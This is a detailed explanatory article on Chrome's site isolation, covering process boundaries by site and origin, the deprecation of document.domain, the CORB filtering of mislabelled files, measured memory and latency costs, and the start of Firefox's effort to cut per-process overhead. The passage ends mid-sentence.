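Chrome's engineers have drawn finer process boundaries since 2019. Extensions can no longer share a process with one another, as they still could that year. Chrome also used to keep a sandboxed iframe in the same process as the surrounding page if both came from the same site. Websites often use sandboxed iframes for content they do not trust, such as files uploaded by users. Since version 127, desktop Chrome has put these iframes in a separate process unless the surrounding page lets them keep their normal origin.

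Chrome can also lock a process to a single origin, such as `https://accounts.example.com`, if a user, an administrator or the website's developer requests it. On desktop computers, it still locks processes to whole sites by default, according to the Chromium project. It originally did this because pages could change their origin, but Chrome now prevents that unless a page's server opts out.

### Five years of engineering

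Most of this work went into preserving features Chrome already had. Engineers had to rebuild the code behind the back button, printing and find-in-page to keep them working.

Reis and colleagues report that the project took five years and about 4,000 commits (recorded sets of code changes) from around 350 people. The 20 most active contributors made 72 percent of the commits. In total, the project added or changed about 450,000 lines in 9,000 files. These are the team's own figures, and the line count includes changes to existing lines, so it does not measure how much Chrome's code grew.

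The engineers had to do this while Google kept releasing new versions of Chrome. They built the new features behind a switch that was off by default. Starting with extensions limited the damage a mistake could do, because that step affected only about 1 percent of page loads. They later found other uses for the same code. For example, Chrome now displays PDF files in out-of-process iframes, which replaced an older system for plugins.

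## How did existing websites keep working?

Chrome's engineers could rewrite browser features such as find-in-page and the back button, but not other people's websites. Developers had built and tested their pages in a single process, and those pages now had to work with their frames spread over several processes.

Most existing websites kept working because the same-origin policy already kept documents from different sites apart. The interactions it allowed between them, such as `postMessage`, were mostly asynchronous, meaning that a script could start one and carry on without waiting for a result. Reis and colleagues report that site isolation was largely invisible to web pages for this reason.

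Some older browser behaviour was incompatible with site isolation. Chrome's engineers preserved it when many pages depended on it, accepting weaker protection, but let it change when few did, leaving developers to adapt.

### Why Chrome isolated sites and not origins

Chrome's engineers drew process boundaries around sites, although boundaries around origins would have matched the same-origin policy exactly. They chose the wider boundary because an old JavaScript feature, `document.domain`, lets a page change its own origin.

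Suppose a page from `a.example.com` contains an iframe from `b.example.com`. They have different origins, so scripts in one can't read the other. But if both run `document.domain = "example.com"`, the browser treats them as one origin. A script in the iframe can then read the text of the surrounding page with `top.document.body.innerText`. This expression returns its result immediately, so both documents have to be in the same process.

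Chrome could not make an exception only for pages that set `document.domain`, because it has to choose a process before a page's scripts run, and a script may set the property at any time after that. According to Chromium, the browser therefore had to prepare every page for a change of origin, although the overwhelming majority never made one. A page's site, by contrast, stays the same whatever its scripts do.

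At the end of 2018, up to 13.4 percent of page loads changed their origin in this way, according to Reis and colleagues. Isolating sites rather than origins kept those pages working and reduced the number of processes by letting several origins share one. But Chrome gave up protecting origins within the same site from one another. An attacker who took over a page on `blog.example.com` could reach data from `accounts.example.com` if the two shared a process.

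The 13.4 percent is an upper limit on the pages that would have broken, because it counts every page that set `document.domain`, whether or not another page then used the access this allowed. Chrome's engineers later found that many pages set it but never used that access.

### Retiring document.domain

Chrome could already run a separate process for each origin in 2019. Chromium's *Strict Origin Isolation Trial* (2019) announced a one-week experiment, starting around 23 May, on Canary, the earliest pre-release version of Chrome. Half of Canary's users would get a process for each origin, and the other half would keep site isolation. The engineers wanted to measure the effect on memory and speed. They kept the trial short and away from ordinary users because they expected it to break pages. In the example above, the iframe's attempt to read the surrounding page would fail with an error.

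In December 2021, Daniel Vogelheim, an engineer on the project, proposed switching `document.domain` off by default. Setting it would then have no effect and produce no error. Developers who needed the old behaviour could have their server send the header `Origin-Agent-Cluster: ?0`. In web standards, an agent cluster is a group of documents that can access one another directly, and the header sets whether the browser groups them by site or by origin.

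Vogelheim proposed making the change in two steps. Chrome would first stop pages from changing their origin, without creating more processes. Its engineers could later give each origin its own process without affecting how websites worked.

Pages grouped by origin also lose some smaller abilities. According to web.dev's *Requesting performance isolation with the Origin-Agent-Cluster header*, they can no longer send compiled WebAssembly modules (programs in a compact format that browsers can run quickly) to other origins of the same site. In Chrome, they cannot share memory with those origins either.

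The plan was to warn developers from Chrome 98 and make the change in Chrome 101. The people who approve changes to Chrome's web features thought three releases was too little notice. They also doubted the usage figures, because few companies let Chrome send usage data to Google, and a feature that was rare on the public web could be common in corporate software.

Replies to Chromium's proposal supported this caution:

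- Meta had "a fair amount of dependencies" on the feature, and its engineers found it hard to locate them all. They asked for a warning at the moment when one page used its access to another, since a warning about the setting alone would not show whether anything depended on it. Vogelheim added this in Chrome 101.
- Salesforce, which sells business software, began scanning its code for the feature and wanted the same warning.
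- Cypress, a tool for testing websites, inserted `document.domain` into the pages it tested.
- Another developer said that the change would affect millions of users, and that fixing the software would take longer than the schedule allowed.

Vogelheim postponed the change to Chrome 105, then to 106, and in May 2022 to 109. By September 2022, pages that used the feature to reach another origin had fallen to about 0.25 percent of page views, from about 0.5 percent in November 2021. (The original proposal had given 0.05 percent for what appears to be the same measure.)

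Even the smaller figure overstated the damage. One well-known media site had adopted the modern method Google recommended for autoplaying videos but had also kept the old one. Chrome therefore counted the site as a user of `document.domain`, although its videos played just as well without the feature.

Vogelheim therefore tested pages by hand, loading each one with the feature on and then off. Nine sites accounted for about half of the remaining use. Seven of them worked as before, one lost a pair of decorative advertising frames, and one lost part of its main content. In a second test, 3 of 50 addresses from Chrome's usage statistics had an obvious problem. If those 50 were typical, the change would visibly break 3/50 of 0.25 percent of page views, which is 0.015 percent, or about one in 6,700.

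The estimate was based on only three failures, all from different national versions of two sites, so the true rate could easily be half or twice the estimate. Yoav Weiss, one of the people who had to approve the change, still considered the estimate about five times what they normally accepted.

Chromium now groups pages by origin unless a website opts out. In *Deprecate document.domain*, a request for Firefox to do the same, zcorpan wrote that the change was due in Chrome 115, on 12 July 2023. Vogelheim had no plan to remove the opt-out, so developers who still need `document.domain` can keep it by adding one header, but their pages are then not protected from other origins of the same site.

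### A process for each origin

The second step came two years later, in September 2025, when Google announced in its *Chrome 141 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025) that Chrome would gradually begin to run each origin in its own process on Windows, macOS and Linux. Google limited the default to computers with at least 4 gigabytes of memory, because the additional processes may use more memory and processor time in total. This possible extra use was the main obstacle left once Chrome had dealt with `document.domain`. Company administrators can switch the feature on or off.

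During a gradual release, two people with the same version of Chrome can have different process boundaries. Chromium's guide to its processes still lists the site as the usual boundary on desktop computers. Microsoft builds Edge on Chromium's code but has been more cautious. *Enable origin-keyed process isolation for improved security* lets administrators turn on the same feature from Edge 141, but it was still off by default in June 2026.

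Other browser makers have not completed even the first step. zcorpan's request for Firefox was still open in January 2026. In *Enable origin-keyed agent clusters by default*, Denicola (2025) asked Apple's WebKit team to follow a change then under way in the HTML standard. The team's public tracker lists the request as new.

### Filtering files with unreliable labels

With separate processes alone, an attacker's page could still request a bank's account page as if it were an image. The image would fail to appear, but the account details would already be in the memory of the attacker's process.

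Chrome's engineers stopped this with a filter in the browser's network code, called Cross-Origin Read Blocking (CORB). It withholds HTML, JSON and XML files that come from other sites, since a page has no proper way to embed them. HTML makes up documents, while JSON and XML mostly carry data. Chrome makes an exception for SVG, an image format written in XML. The filter does not apply to iframes, because an iframe from another site has its own process. It lets through scripts, style sheets, images, audio and video, since pages commonly load them from other sites.

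Servers label each file with its type, but the labels are often wrong. Reis and colleagues found that many JavaScript libraries are labeled `text/html`. If Chrome had relied on the labels, it would have withheld these libraries and broken every page that needed them. The research browsers OP2 and IBOS checked the start of a response to confirm that it was HTML, but their test would have rejected legitimate scripts that begin with `<!--`, which opens a comment in HTML and is also valid in JavaScript.

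CORB looks for positive evidence that a file's contents match its label. Suppose a shop's page loads a script for its menus from another site, whose server labels the script as HTML. Chrome checks the response for evidence that it really is HTML.

1. The other site has not sent a header that permits the shop's page to read the file, so the check continues.
2. The label is `text/html`, one of the types that Chrome withholds.
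3. The response does not include the header `X-Content-Type-Options: nosniff`, with which a server forbids browsers to second-guess its labels. Chrome therefore examines the first bytes of the file.
4. After skipping any HTML comment, Chrome finds `var menu = {`. This is JavaScript, so Chrome passes the file to the renderer process and the shop's menus work.

A bank's account page would have the same label but begin with `<!doctype html>`, and Chrome would withhold it. Other combinations come out like this:

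| Label | Start of the file | `nosniff` header | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | `<!doctype html>` | No | Withheld |
| HTML | `var menu = {` | No | Passed on |
| HTML | `var menu = {` | Yes | Withheld |
| HTML | Text that is valid as both HTML and JavaScript | No | Passed on |
| SVG image | Image data in XML | No | Passed on |

In the third row, withholding the script breaks nothing, because browsers already refuse to run a mislabeled script sent with that header. Reis and colleagues advise developers to send the header with sensitive files, so that protecting those files does not depend on a guess. In the fourth row, Chrome lets through a file that could be a private document, because it could also be a script a page needs.

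CORB blocked less than 1 percent of responses, usually with no visible effect on the page. If Chrome had relied on Content-Type labels alone, it would have blocked 20 percent. Not all of the additional blocking would have visibly broken pages, but Chrome could not have released a filter that blocked one in five responses.

This decision gave up more protection than the choice to isolate sites rather than origins. When Chrome cannot confirm that a file is HTML, JSON or XML, it lets the file through, and CORB does not protect private images or scripts at all. Chrome's engineers protected the files they could recognize without first asking websites to correct their labels or mark their sensitive files, because every site that did nothing would have stayed unprotected. They left developers to protect the rest. A server can send a `Cross-Origin-Resource-Policy` header to keep a file out of other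 sites' pages. It can also read the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header that browsers attach to each request and refuse requests from other sites.

Chrome's engineers later extended the filter to PDF files. Its intended successor, Opaque Response Blocking (ORB), is designed to reverse the default and let a response through only if the browser can identify it as something a page may embed, such as an image or a script. The Chromium project names both CORB and ORB as the filters that keep sensitive responses out of a renderer process. On the project's public page, Reis and colleagues still list the need to tolerate mislabelled files as one of the limits of site isolation.

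### What developers had to change

Site isolation changed some behaviour that pages could observe. The most noticeable change was to layout, the calculation of the position and size of everything on a page. When all of a page's frames shared a process, the browser calculated their layout together. With several processes, one frame's layout can finish before another's.

Suppose a page enlarges an iframe containing a chart and then sends it a message to redraw. The message may now arrive before the iframe's process receives the new size, so the chart comes out too small. This disrupted some pages, but Chrome's engineers decided not to restore the old behavior, in which the size update came first. The HTML standard had never guaranteed that order, and Reis and colleagues found relatively few affected sites. They proposed stating in the standard that layout across frames is asynchronous.

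Developers had to make a small repair to the affected pages. They could include the new size in the message or, from Chrome 68, make the page recalculate its layout before sending the message. Google explained the change in the Chrome for Developers guide *Site Isolation for web developers*.

An iframe can also crash or stop responding while the page around it keeps running. If the page expects an answer from the iframe, it may then behave oddly. Reis and colleagues considered this rare, and most users would rather lose an advertisement or a video player than the whole page.

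Site isolation made scripts that run when a page closes less reliable. They may not run when the user closes the tab, and messages they send to other frames may not arrive, which Reis and colleagues list as a known issue. Developers who test pages with Chrome's security checks turned off may also have to turn off site isolation to access frames from other origins.

Web pages were not supposed to be able to detect site isolation, since developers might then write code that depended on it. Chrome's engineers fixed some bugs that revealed it, such as error messages that differed when a frame was in another process. A page can still detect it by timing its messages, which take slightly longer to reach another process. Nobody had reported a page that broke because of this.

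A browser extension can insert scripts into the pages a user visits, for example to show the definition of a word. These scripts run in the page's own renderer process. Many extension developers used them to request data from any site the extension had permission to access, but they lost that ability.

CORB could not allow this safely, because the browser process cannot tell an extension script's requests apart from those forged by an attacker who has taken over the renderer process. To keep extensions working, CORB at first had to let through responses from every site that an active extension could access, and many extensions could access all sites. A user with one such extension would have lost much of CORB's protection against an attacker who controlled a renderer.

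Preserving this behaviour would have weakened protection too much, so Google began to withdraw it and helped developers adapt. The extension's own process now has to make the request. In a dictionary extension, for example, the inserted script sends the word to that process, which fetches the definition and sends it back. Users keep the feature, but the developer has to rewrite part of the extension. Chromium advises developers to trust messages from inserted scripts less than they trust the extension's own code, because those scripts still share a process with the web page.

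### Releasing it in stages

Chrome's engineers could not test every website in advance, so they introduced the new design gradually. During development, volunteers switched it on and reported what broke. For ordinary users, Chrome at first separated only extensions from web pages.

Google next let company administrators list websites, such as those with valuable internal data, that Chrome would each give a separate process. The companies that tried this option reported at least 24 problems before Google released site isolation for all sites, according to Reis and colleagues.

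For each of these stages, and for the full version, Google first enabled the feature for a random share of users and compared their browsers with those of other users. This works well for measuring memory, speed and crashes. It is less suitable for finding broken websites, as Charles Reis pointed out in the later discussion of `document.domain` on Chromium's mailing list, because engineers find it harder to reproduce a reported fault when only some users have the feature. Reis preferred to enable such a change for everyone in the development version and keep an easy way to reverse it. Mike Taylor replied that breaking some users' pages was still better than breaking everyone's.

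In the several months after the full release, the team received around 20 reports of bugs in the implementation and soon fixed most of them. The number was low partly because the earlier stages had already uncovered many faults, and it excludes pages that failed without anyone telling Google. None of the reported bugs was serious enough for Google to switch site isolation off.

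## What did site isolation cost Chrome in memory and speed?

Site isolation raised Chrome's total memory use by 9 to 13 percent and made pages about 2 percent slower to show their first content. Reis and colleagues, the team that built the feature, measured this in a two-week experiment that began on 1 October 2018. They compared two equal-sized groups of ordinary users running Chrome 69 on Windows desktops and laptops, one with site isolation and one without. Chrome sent the measurements to Google under pseudonyms, as it does unless a user opts out.

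### The field experiment

The team reported percentiles because averages would have hidden the difference between someone with two tabs open and someone with fifty. A quarter of the measurements fall below the 25th percentile, half fall below the 50th (the median), and 99% fall below the 99th. The table shows the total memory used by all of Chrome's processes, including the browser process.

| Percentile | Without site isolation | With site isolation | Increase |
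|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 353 MB | 398 MB | 45 MB (13%) |
| 50th | 610 MB | 685 MB | 75 MB (12%) |
| 75th | 1,118 MB | 1,241 MB | 123 MB (11%) |
| 95th | 2,857 MB | 3,131 MB | 274 MB (10%) |
| 99th | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 497 MB (9%) |

The heaviest users had the smallest percentage increase but by far the largest increase in megabytes. On a computer with 8 GB of memory, the extra 75 MB at the median is about 1 percent of the total, and the extra 497 MB at the 99th percentile is about 6 percent.

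The number of renderer processes grew much faster than memory use, while the typical process became smaller.

| Measure | Percentile | Without site isolation | With site isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes | 50th | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Renderer processes | 99th | 35.0 | 52.7 |
| Memory per renderer process | 50th | 87.2 MB | 42.3 MB |
| Memory per renderer process | 99th | 714.2 MB | 509.7 MB |

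The engineers also checked whether people with site isolation had used their browsers less, which would have made the increase in memory use look too small. The two groups loaded about the same number of pages. The number of open tabs was at most 1.5 percent lower with site isolation, with the largest difference at the 99th percentile.

### Why half again as many processes needed so little extra memory

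When Chrome moves an advertisement from the news page's process into its own, most of the memory used by its text, images and scripts moves with it. The extra memory is what every process needs to run, however little content it holds.

Suppose a news page and its advertisements use 200 MB in one process, and each additional process adds 20 MB of overhead. If Chrome moves 60 MB of advertisements to a second process, the first uses 140 MB and the second 80 MB. The total is 220 MB, so Chrome has twice as many processes but uses only 10 percent more memory.

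The field results give a rough estimate of how much memory each extra process used. At the 99th percentile, site isolation added about 18 renderer processes and 497 MB of memory, or about 28 MB per process. At the median, the figure was about 42 MB. Neither number is exact, because the browsers that used the most memory were not necessarily those with the most processes. Still, a few dozen megabytes is small compared with the hundreds that a large web application can use, which helps explain why the percentage increase was lowest among the heaviest users.

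Some of the extra memory and time goes to duplicated data. *Revisiting Process-per-Site*, a Chrome design document (haraken, 2023), notes, for example, that each renderer process has its own cache of decoded scripts, fonts, style sheets and images. Someone with three Google Docs open in three tabs has three such caches, and each process has to fill its own from the disk or the network.

The median renderer process used half as much memory with site isolation, partly because the many small processes added for embedded content pulled the median down. The largest processes shrank by less than a third.

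Site isolation also shortened the lifetime of renderer processes, by 4.3 percent at the median and 55.5 percent at the 99th percentile. When a process ends, the operating system recovers all of its memory, while a running process may keep memory it no longer needs. Belshe (2008) had promoted this as an advantage of Chrome's original design, and invited readers to open ten tabs in Chrome and in a single-process browser, close nine of them and compare the memory still in use. With site isolation, Chrome can often end a process when a tab moves to another site, even if the tab stays open.

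### Sharing processes between pages of one site

Site isolation still lets pages from the same site share a process, and Chrome's engineers used this to limit the number of processes. They allowed sharing more readily for iframes than for tabs.

Before creating a process for an iframe, Chrome looks for an existing process for the same site, in any tab, and uses that if it finds one. *Consolidate isolated origin subframes into existing processes*, a Chromium code change, was made during the project's development because every Google tab contained a sign-in iframe, and each had been getting its own process. Ten open Google tabs would have had ten processes for copies of the same small frame, but after the change one process could run them all.

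Frames that share a process can slow each other down, and a crash in one takes down the others. Reis and colleagues accepted these drawbacks for iframes because iframes usually need fewer resources than the pages around them.

Tabs are more demanding, because several large documents or mailboxes in one process would compete for processor time, and the process could grow until it performed badly. An early Chromium mode put all of a site's tabs in one process, and the Chromium project says this generally led to poor usability when there were too many tabs.

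Chrome therefore gave unrelated tabs separate processes until the number of processes reached a soft limit, which depended on the computer's memory. Suppose the limit is 100, and a user has 50 tabs open from `example.com` and 50 from `example.org`, each in its own process. If the user opens another `example.com` tab, Chrome puts it in one of the 50 existing `example.com` processes, chosen at random. But if the user opens a page from `chromium.org`, Chrome has to create a 101st process, because no existing process may hold that site. The limit has to be soft because a user can always open more sites than it allows for.

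Extensions could have used up the process limit and forced web pages to share processes too early, so Chrome counts extension processes toward the limit only until they reach a third of it.

In the experiment, users at the 99th percentile had pages from about 42 different sites open, so Chrome needed at least 42 processes. It used about 53. The team estimated that it would have needed about 80 if it had never shared a process between separate instances of a site, so sharing avoided about 27 of a possible 38 processes. At roughly 28 MB each, those 27 processes would have added about 750 MB, more than the whole memory increase that site isolation caused at that percentile.

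### Hiding the time it takes to start a process

Site isolation also raised the share of Chrome navigations that switched to a different process from 5.73 percent to 56 percent. Starting a process takes time, so the engineers had to keep these switches from making users wait.

Chrome reduced the delay by starting the new process while it waited for the website's server to respond. If the server takes 200 milliseconds to respond and the process takes 50 to start, doing both at once takes 200 milliseconds instead of 250. This works less well if the server redirects the browser to another site. Chrome also let scripts that run when a page closes finish in the background, after the new page had appeared.

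When the user presses the back button, Chrome can often load the page from its cache without waiting for a server, so starting a renderer process accounts for much more of the delay. For these cases, the engineers added a spare process, an empty renderer process that Chrome starts in advance. When a navigation needs the spare, Chrome locks it to the destination site and starts another in the background.

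An idle process uses memory, so Chrome does not keep a spare process on devices with little memory, when memory is running short, or after the browser has passed the soft process limit. Users with the most constrained computers therefore have to wait for processes to start.

Reis and colleagues measured speed as the time from the start of a navigation until Chrome first drew some of the page's content, such as text or an image. The last column of the table gives the increase they found with site isolation but no spare process.

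| Navigations | Percentile | Without site isolation | With site isolation | Increase | Increase with no spare process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25th | 457 ms | 467 ms | 2.25% | 5.1% |
| All | 99th | 14.6 s | 14.8 s | 1.58% | 2.4% |
| Back and forward | 25th | 177 ms | 227 ms | 28.3% | 40.7% |
| Back and forward | 99th | 4,637 ms | 4,952 ms | 6.8% | 12.5% |

Without a spare process, site isolation would have added about 23 milliseconds at the 25th percentile of all navigations. With one, it added about 10 milliseconds, less than one frame on a screen that refreshes 60 times a second. For back and forward navigations, the spare process reduced the added delay by a smaller proportion, from about 72 milliseconds to 50, or three frames. A page with iframes from several sites may need several new processes at once, and Chrome had only one spare.

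The percentages are larger for fast pages because the same delay is a larger share of a short wait. Slow back and forward navigations had longer delays in absolute terms, about a third of a second at the 99th percentile.

A more recent measurement comes from Electron, a framework for building desktop applications with Chromium's code. *perf* (codebytere, 2026), a change to Electron, gave an application's first window a renderer process that had been started in advance. On Linux, this cut the time from creating the window to running its first script from 36 to 21 milliseconds. codebytere expected a larger saving on systems that create processes more slowly. This is one developer's figure for a different product, but it shows that starting a renderer process still takes long enough to be worth doing in advance.

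### Content that Chrome left together

The engineers also reduced the number of processes by isolating sites instead of origins, and by leaving images, extensions, same-site sandboxed iframes and `data:` URL iframes in shared processes. A `data:` URL contains the iframe's whole content.

Process sharing and the spare process kept different sites separate, but these choices reduced protection. The team prioritized separating pages from different sites and planned to measure the overhead of further separation later.

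Chrome has since added several of these finer boundaries, so it has taken on some of the overhead it avoided in 2018. The 9 to 13 percent figure does not include this later overhead.

### Scrolling, typing and processor use

Scrolling became slightly slower, because the browser process sometimes had to ask a renderer process which frame should receive the input.

| Action | Percentile | Delay without site isolation | Delay with site isolation | Increase |
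|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling with a mouse | 50th | 21.8 ms | 22.1 ms | 1.3% |
| Scrolling with a mouse | 99th | 228.8 ms | 248.6 ms | 8.6% |
| Scrolling by touch | 50th | 18.4 ms | 18.9 ms | 2.6% |
| Scrolling by touch | 99th | 134.0 ms | 148.3 ms | 10.7% |

Typing needs no such request, and its latency hardly changed. The team found no significant difference at the median or the 99th percentile, and a delay of 0.4 milliseconds at the 75th. Reis and colleagues expected to make scrolling faster by letting the browser process, in most cases, find the right frame without help.

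Site isolation gave the browser process more messages to pass between renderer processes, and its average processor use at the 99th percentile rose from 32.0 to 34.6 percent. Each renderer process had less to do, and its average use fell by about a third, from 47.7 to 31.8 percent. There were also about 50 percent more renderer processes at that percentile. If the increase in processes and the fall in use occurred in the same browsers, the renderer processes' total use would have stayed almost the same (1.5 × 0.67 ≈ 1). They may not have, so this only suggests that site isolation divided up the work without adding much to it.

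Dividing a page among processes can also make it more responsive, because most computers have several processor cores that can run different processes at the same time. If an advertisement runs a slow script in its own process, the page around it can still respond to the user. The page-loading figures include both the benefit of running processes in parallel and the time spent starting them, and the benefit probably helped to keep the overall delay small.

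### Why one page could need 89 percent more memory

Reis and colleagues also tested individual pages in the lab, and some of the results look much worse. They chose the top-ranked and 50th-ranked sites in each of five categories (news, sports, games, shopping and home), plus google.com. They loaded each page alone in a fresh copy of Chrome 69, with and without site isolation. They replayed recorded network data so that slow servers could not affect the comparison. They repeated each test five times and used the median.

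The largest memory increase was on wowprogress.com, a site for players of an online game. With site isolation, its page needed ten renderer processes instead of one, and Chrome's memory use rose by 89 percent, or nearly 10 percent for each additional process.

The percentage increase in memory use depended on how much memory a page already used, as well as on how many processes it needed. The pages from amazon.com and seatguru.com each needed five processes, but memory use rose by 5 percent for Amazon and 31 percent for SeatGuru. Amazon's page used much more memory to begin with, so the four additional processes made less difference. Google's home page had no iframes from other sites and needed no additional process, but Chrome still used 4 percent more memory for it because of the spare process.

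These results are compatible with the 9 to 13 percent from the field, because the laboratory tests removed most of the conditions that keep the percentage down. With only one tab open, Chrome could not share a process with another tab. If a user has ten news pages open, each with one advertisement from each of the same three companies, Chrome can run all 30 advertisements in three processes. Someone who tested one of those pages alone would also count three processes, and might conclude that ten pages need 30.

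The median user in the field experiment had four tabs open, and pages with as many iframes as wowprogress.com may make up only a small part of most people's browsing. The field figures are the better guide to site isolation's overhead for Chrome's users as a group. The laboratory figures are more useful for predicting the overhead of a particular page, or for someone who opens one page full of advertisements on a computer with little memory. In an earlier study, Dong and colleagues visited popular sites one after another, and Reis and colleagues pointed out that such a test also misses sharing between tabs.

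Most pages appeared sooner with site isolation in the laboratory, but slightly later in the field experiment. The laboratory improvement arose partly because the recorded data arrived quickly. This made the time needed to start a process a larger share of the wait, and the spare process removed much of that startup time. The improvement did not depend on how many processes a page used.

### How far the figures can be trusted

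The engineers who measured these costs had spent five years building the feature and were arguing that it was practical. They still published results that weakened their case, including the 89 percent and the slower back button. They also released the script for their laboratory tests so that other people could repeat them. Nobody outside Google can repeat the field experiment, because it requires control over Chrome on a large number of users' computers.

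The experiment covered only Windows, although Google had also switched on site isolation on macOS, Linux and ChromeOS, and it left out people who had turned off reporting. It also took place before the team had finished the checks that stop an attacker who has taken over a renderer process. Chrome did not offer that protection in full until version 77, so the measurements cannot include all of its effect on memory and speed.

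The speed comparison may also understate how much site isolation slows Chrome. Chrome removes its compiler protections against Spectre where site isolation is on. If the group without site isolation still had those protections, they slowed its pages somewhat, and the experiment measured the slowdown from replacing one defence with another, not from adding site isolation to an unprotected browser.

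Google's earlier public estimates were similar or higher. When Chrome 63 first let companies turn on site isolation, Google predicted in its documentation that memory use would rise by 10 to 20 percent, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Chrome Update Focuses on Enterprise Security*. By the launch in July 2018, Google put the increase at about 10 to 13 percent in real use. In the experiment three months later, the increase was 9 to 13 percent.

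The top of the range therefore fell from 20 to 13 percent in less than a year. Improvements to Chrome may have caused part of the fall and better measurement the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

The Chrome team had already found its compiler protections slow and incomplete, and it decided that site isolation was worth the extra memory. Google made that choice for users by switching site isolation on, and few would have known how much memory their browser used before.

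### Chrome's processes since 2018

Google does not appear to have published a newer figure for the total overhead. The project's page, by Reis and colleagues, still gives the estimate of 10 to 13 percent for Chrome 67. Chromium also does not seem to have published the results of its 2019 trial of isolating every origin. Individual changes to Chrome give some idea of how its engineers have continued to trade memory against speed.

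In July 2019, a change to *base/allocator* (Lizé, 2019) made Chrome's processes regularly return unused memory to the operating system. In an experiment, this saved between 0.7 and 5 MB per renderer process on Windows and Android. It used about 0.01 percent of the main thread's processor time when the browser was idle. At the 99th percentile of the 2018 experiment, site isolation had added about 18 processes and 497 MB, so the change would have recovered roughly 12 to 90 MB of that memory. Lizé warned that Chrome's usual statistics might not show the saving and might even show a slight increase in memory use.

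Another change concerned processes for iframes. A user who moves from one news article to the next may close an advertisement's process just before the new article needs one for the same advertising company. Chrome's engineers tried keeping such processes alive for a few seconds. Chromium's *Add SubframeShutdownDelay experiment* compared several ways of choosing the delay:

- Chrome could use the same delay every time.
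- It could look at the last five times an iframe had loaded and see how recently a suitable process had ended. It then chose a delay of up to 8 seconds that would have been long enough in most of those cases.
- It could wait 2 seconds on a computer with less than 8 gigabytes of available memory and longer, up to 8 seconds, on one with more.

The constant delay worked best, according to Chromium's *subframe-reuse*, and Chrome has used it by default since version 107. It uses a little more memory for a few seconds to avoid starting another process.

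In 2023 haraken proposed that Chrome put tabs from the same site in one process even when memory was plentiful, up to a fixed number of tabs per process, such as two, four or six. The tabs could share one cache of scripts and images. haraken expected most websites to load faster and use less memory but respond slightly more slowly to the user, and expected heavy applications such as Google Docs to lose more responsiveness. The proposal excluded pages whose developers had asked for separate processes.

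Google tested the idea on a small group of users. Tapuska warned web developers in *Chrome Experiment* that pausing one tab to look for a bug could freeze other tabs in the same process, and that memory measurements for one page could include data from another. To limit such problems, according to Chromium's code, Chrome does not add a tab to a shared process if developer tools are attached to a page there or if the process lacks enough memory for another page. Google does not appear to have announced the experiment's results.

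By 2025 Chrome's engineers were also making changes that allowed more processes. Chrome 141's settings file (Chromium, 2022) removes the soft process limit by default, so tabs from the same site no longer have to start sharing processes when the browser passes a certain number of them. Chromium's guide still described the limit in June 2026, but it may be out of date. The settings file also lets Chrome prepare an additional spare process when idle. Jin (2025), in *Improve third-party NTPs creation performance by using spare renderer*, proposed using the spare process for new-tab pages supplied by other companies, which would let those pages open sooner.

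Other code from August 2025 included two optional features to make sharing more selective. One would stop Chrome from adding iframes to a process that already used more than a certain amount of memory. The other would keep a process after all its pages had closed and reuse it, which saves the time needed to start a new one. The engineers described this reuse as an experiment whose value they still had to establish.

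Returning unused memory reduces Chrome's memory use, while additional spare processes, finer boundaries and the removal of the soft limit probably increase it. Web pages and computers have also changed since 2018, so the current memory overhead could be higher or lower than 9 to 13 percent. Outsiders would need another large comparison like the one from October 2018 to find out.

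## How did Firefox make room for many more processes?

In July 2018, when Google had just switched on site isolation for nearly all of Chrome's desktop users, Firefox ran web pages in four content processes. Mozilla's engineers expected site isolation to require at least 100 in an average session. Before loading any pages, 100 of these processes would have used between a fifth and almost half of an 8 GB computer's memory. Mozilla therefore had to reduce the memory each empty process used before it could release site isolation.

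### A budget of 10 megabytes

Maglione (2018), in *Fission MemShrink Newsletter #1*, asked all of Firefox's developers to help reduce the overhead to less than 10 MB per process. (MemShrink is Mozilla's name for its efforts to reduce Firefox's memory use.)

| | Overhead per process | Overhead for 100 processes |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, July 2018 | 17–21 MB | 1.7–2.1 GB |
| Linux and macOS, July 2018 | 25–35 MB | 2.5–3.5 GB |
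| Target | Under 10 MB | Under 1 GB |

The number of processes depends on how many sites a user has open, so the engineers could not choose it. They arrived at 100 by counting the origins that typical pages on popular sites loaded, mostly in iframes for advertisements and social media buttons. One page on the news site TechCrunch regularly loaded 30. In the discussion after the newsletter, Mozilla engineer Randell Jesup reported that ten tabs in Chrome with site isolation had produced about 80 renderer processes.

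Most people probably needed far fewer than 100 processes. In Chrome's field experiment three months later, the median was about 6 renderer processes and the 99th percentile was about 53. Firefox users may have had different habits, but 100 seems more typical of very heavy use than of an average session.

Mozilla had reason to doubt that it could reach the target. In *An analysis of content process memory overhead*, Nethercote (2016) opened four simple pages in one content process, then in four processes, and divided the extra memory by three. Each additional process used about 38 MB on Linux. Nethercote concluded that Firefox could not go beyond four processes, or perhaps eight, without big improvements, and had trouble seeing how to make them.

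### Firefox's own JavaScript

The largest part of the overhead, about 11 of the 38 MB that Nethercote measured, came from Firefox's own scripts. Mozilla writes much of the browser's interface in JavaScript, and every content process loaded some of this code to connect web pages with the rest of the browser.

Andrew McCreight, another Mozilla engineer, believed that other browsers did not write their interfaces in JavaScript. If developers compile a program before releasing it, the operating system can load one read-only copy of the code for all its processes. A JavaScript engine prepares scripts while the browser is running, which makes the result harder to share between processes.

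Firefox still used less memory than Chrome in total because it ran fewer processes. *Doubling the Number of Content Processes in Firefox*, a collection of posts by Mozilla engineer Eric Rahm, reports a test that opened 30 pages on Windows 10 before either browser had site isolation. Chrome used 1,382 MB, while Firefox used 839 MB with four content processes and 905 MB with eight. Site isolation threatened this advantage. A Mozilla engineer later wrote that other browsers had lower overhead per process, and that Firefox compared worst when the open pages were small.

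### Hundreds of small savings

On Windows, the developers had to remove at least 7 MB from every process to get from 17 MB to 10 MB. Maglione calculated how many savings of each size would add up to 1 MB.

| Size of each saving | Number needed for 1 MB |
|---|---|
| 250 KB | 4 |
| 100 KB | 10 |
| 75 KB | 13 |
| 50 KB | 20 |
| 20 KB | 50 |
| 10 KB | 100 |
| 5 KB | 200 |

The developers needed all seven rows rather than just one, because Firefox did not contain enough places where they could save 250 KB. Together, the rows comprise 397 separate savings totaling 7 MB. Saving 50 KB is trivial in one process but amounts to 5 MB across 100, so Maglione wanted the developers to make every available saving of at least 50 KB.

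The first newsletter described several kinds of changes:

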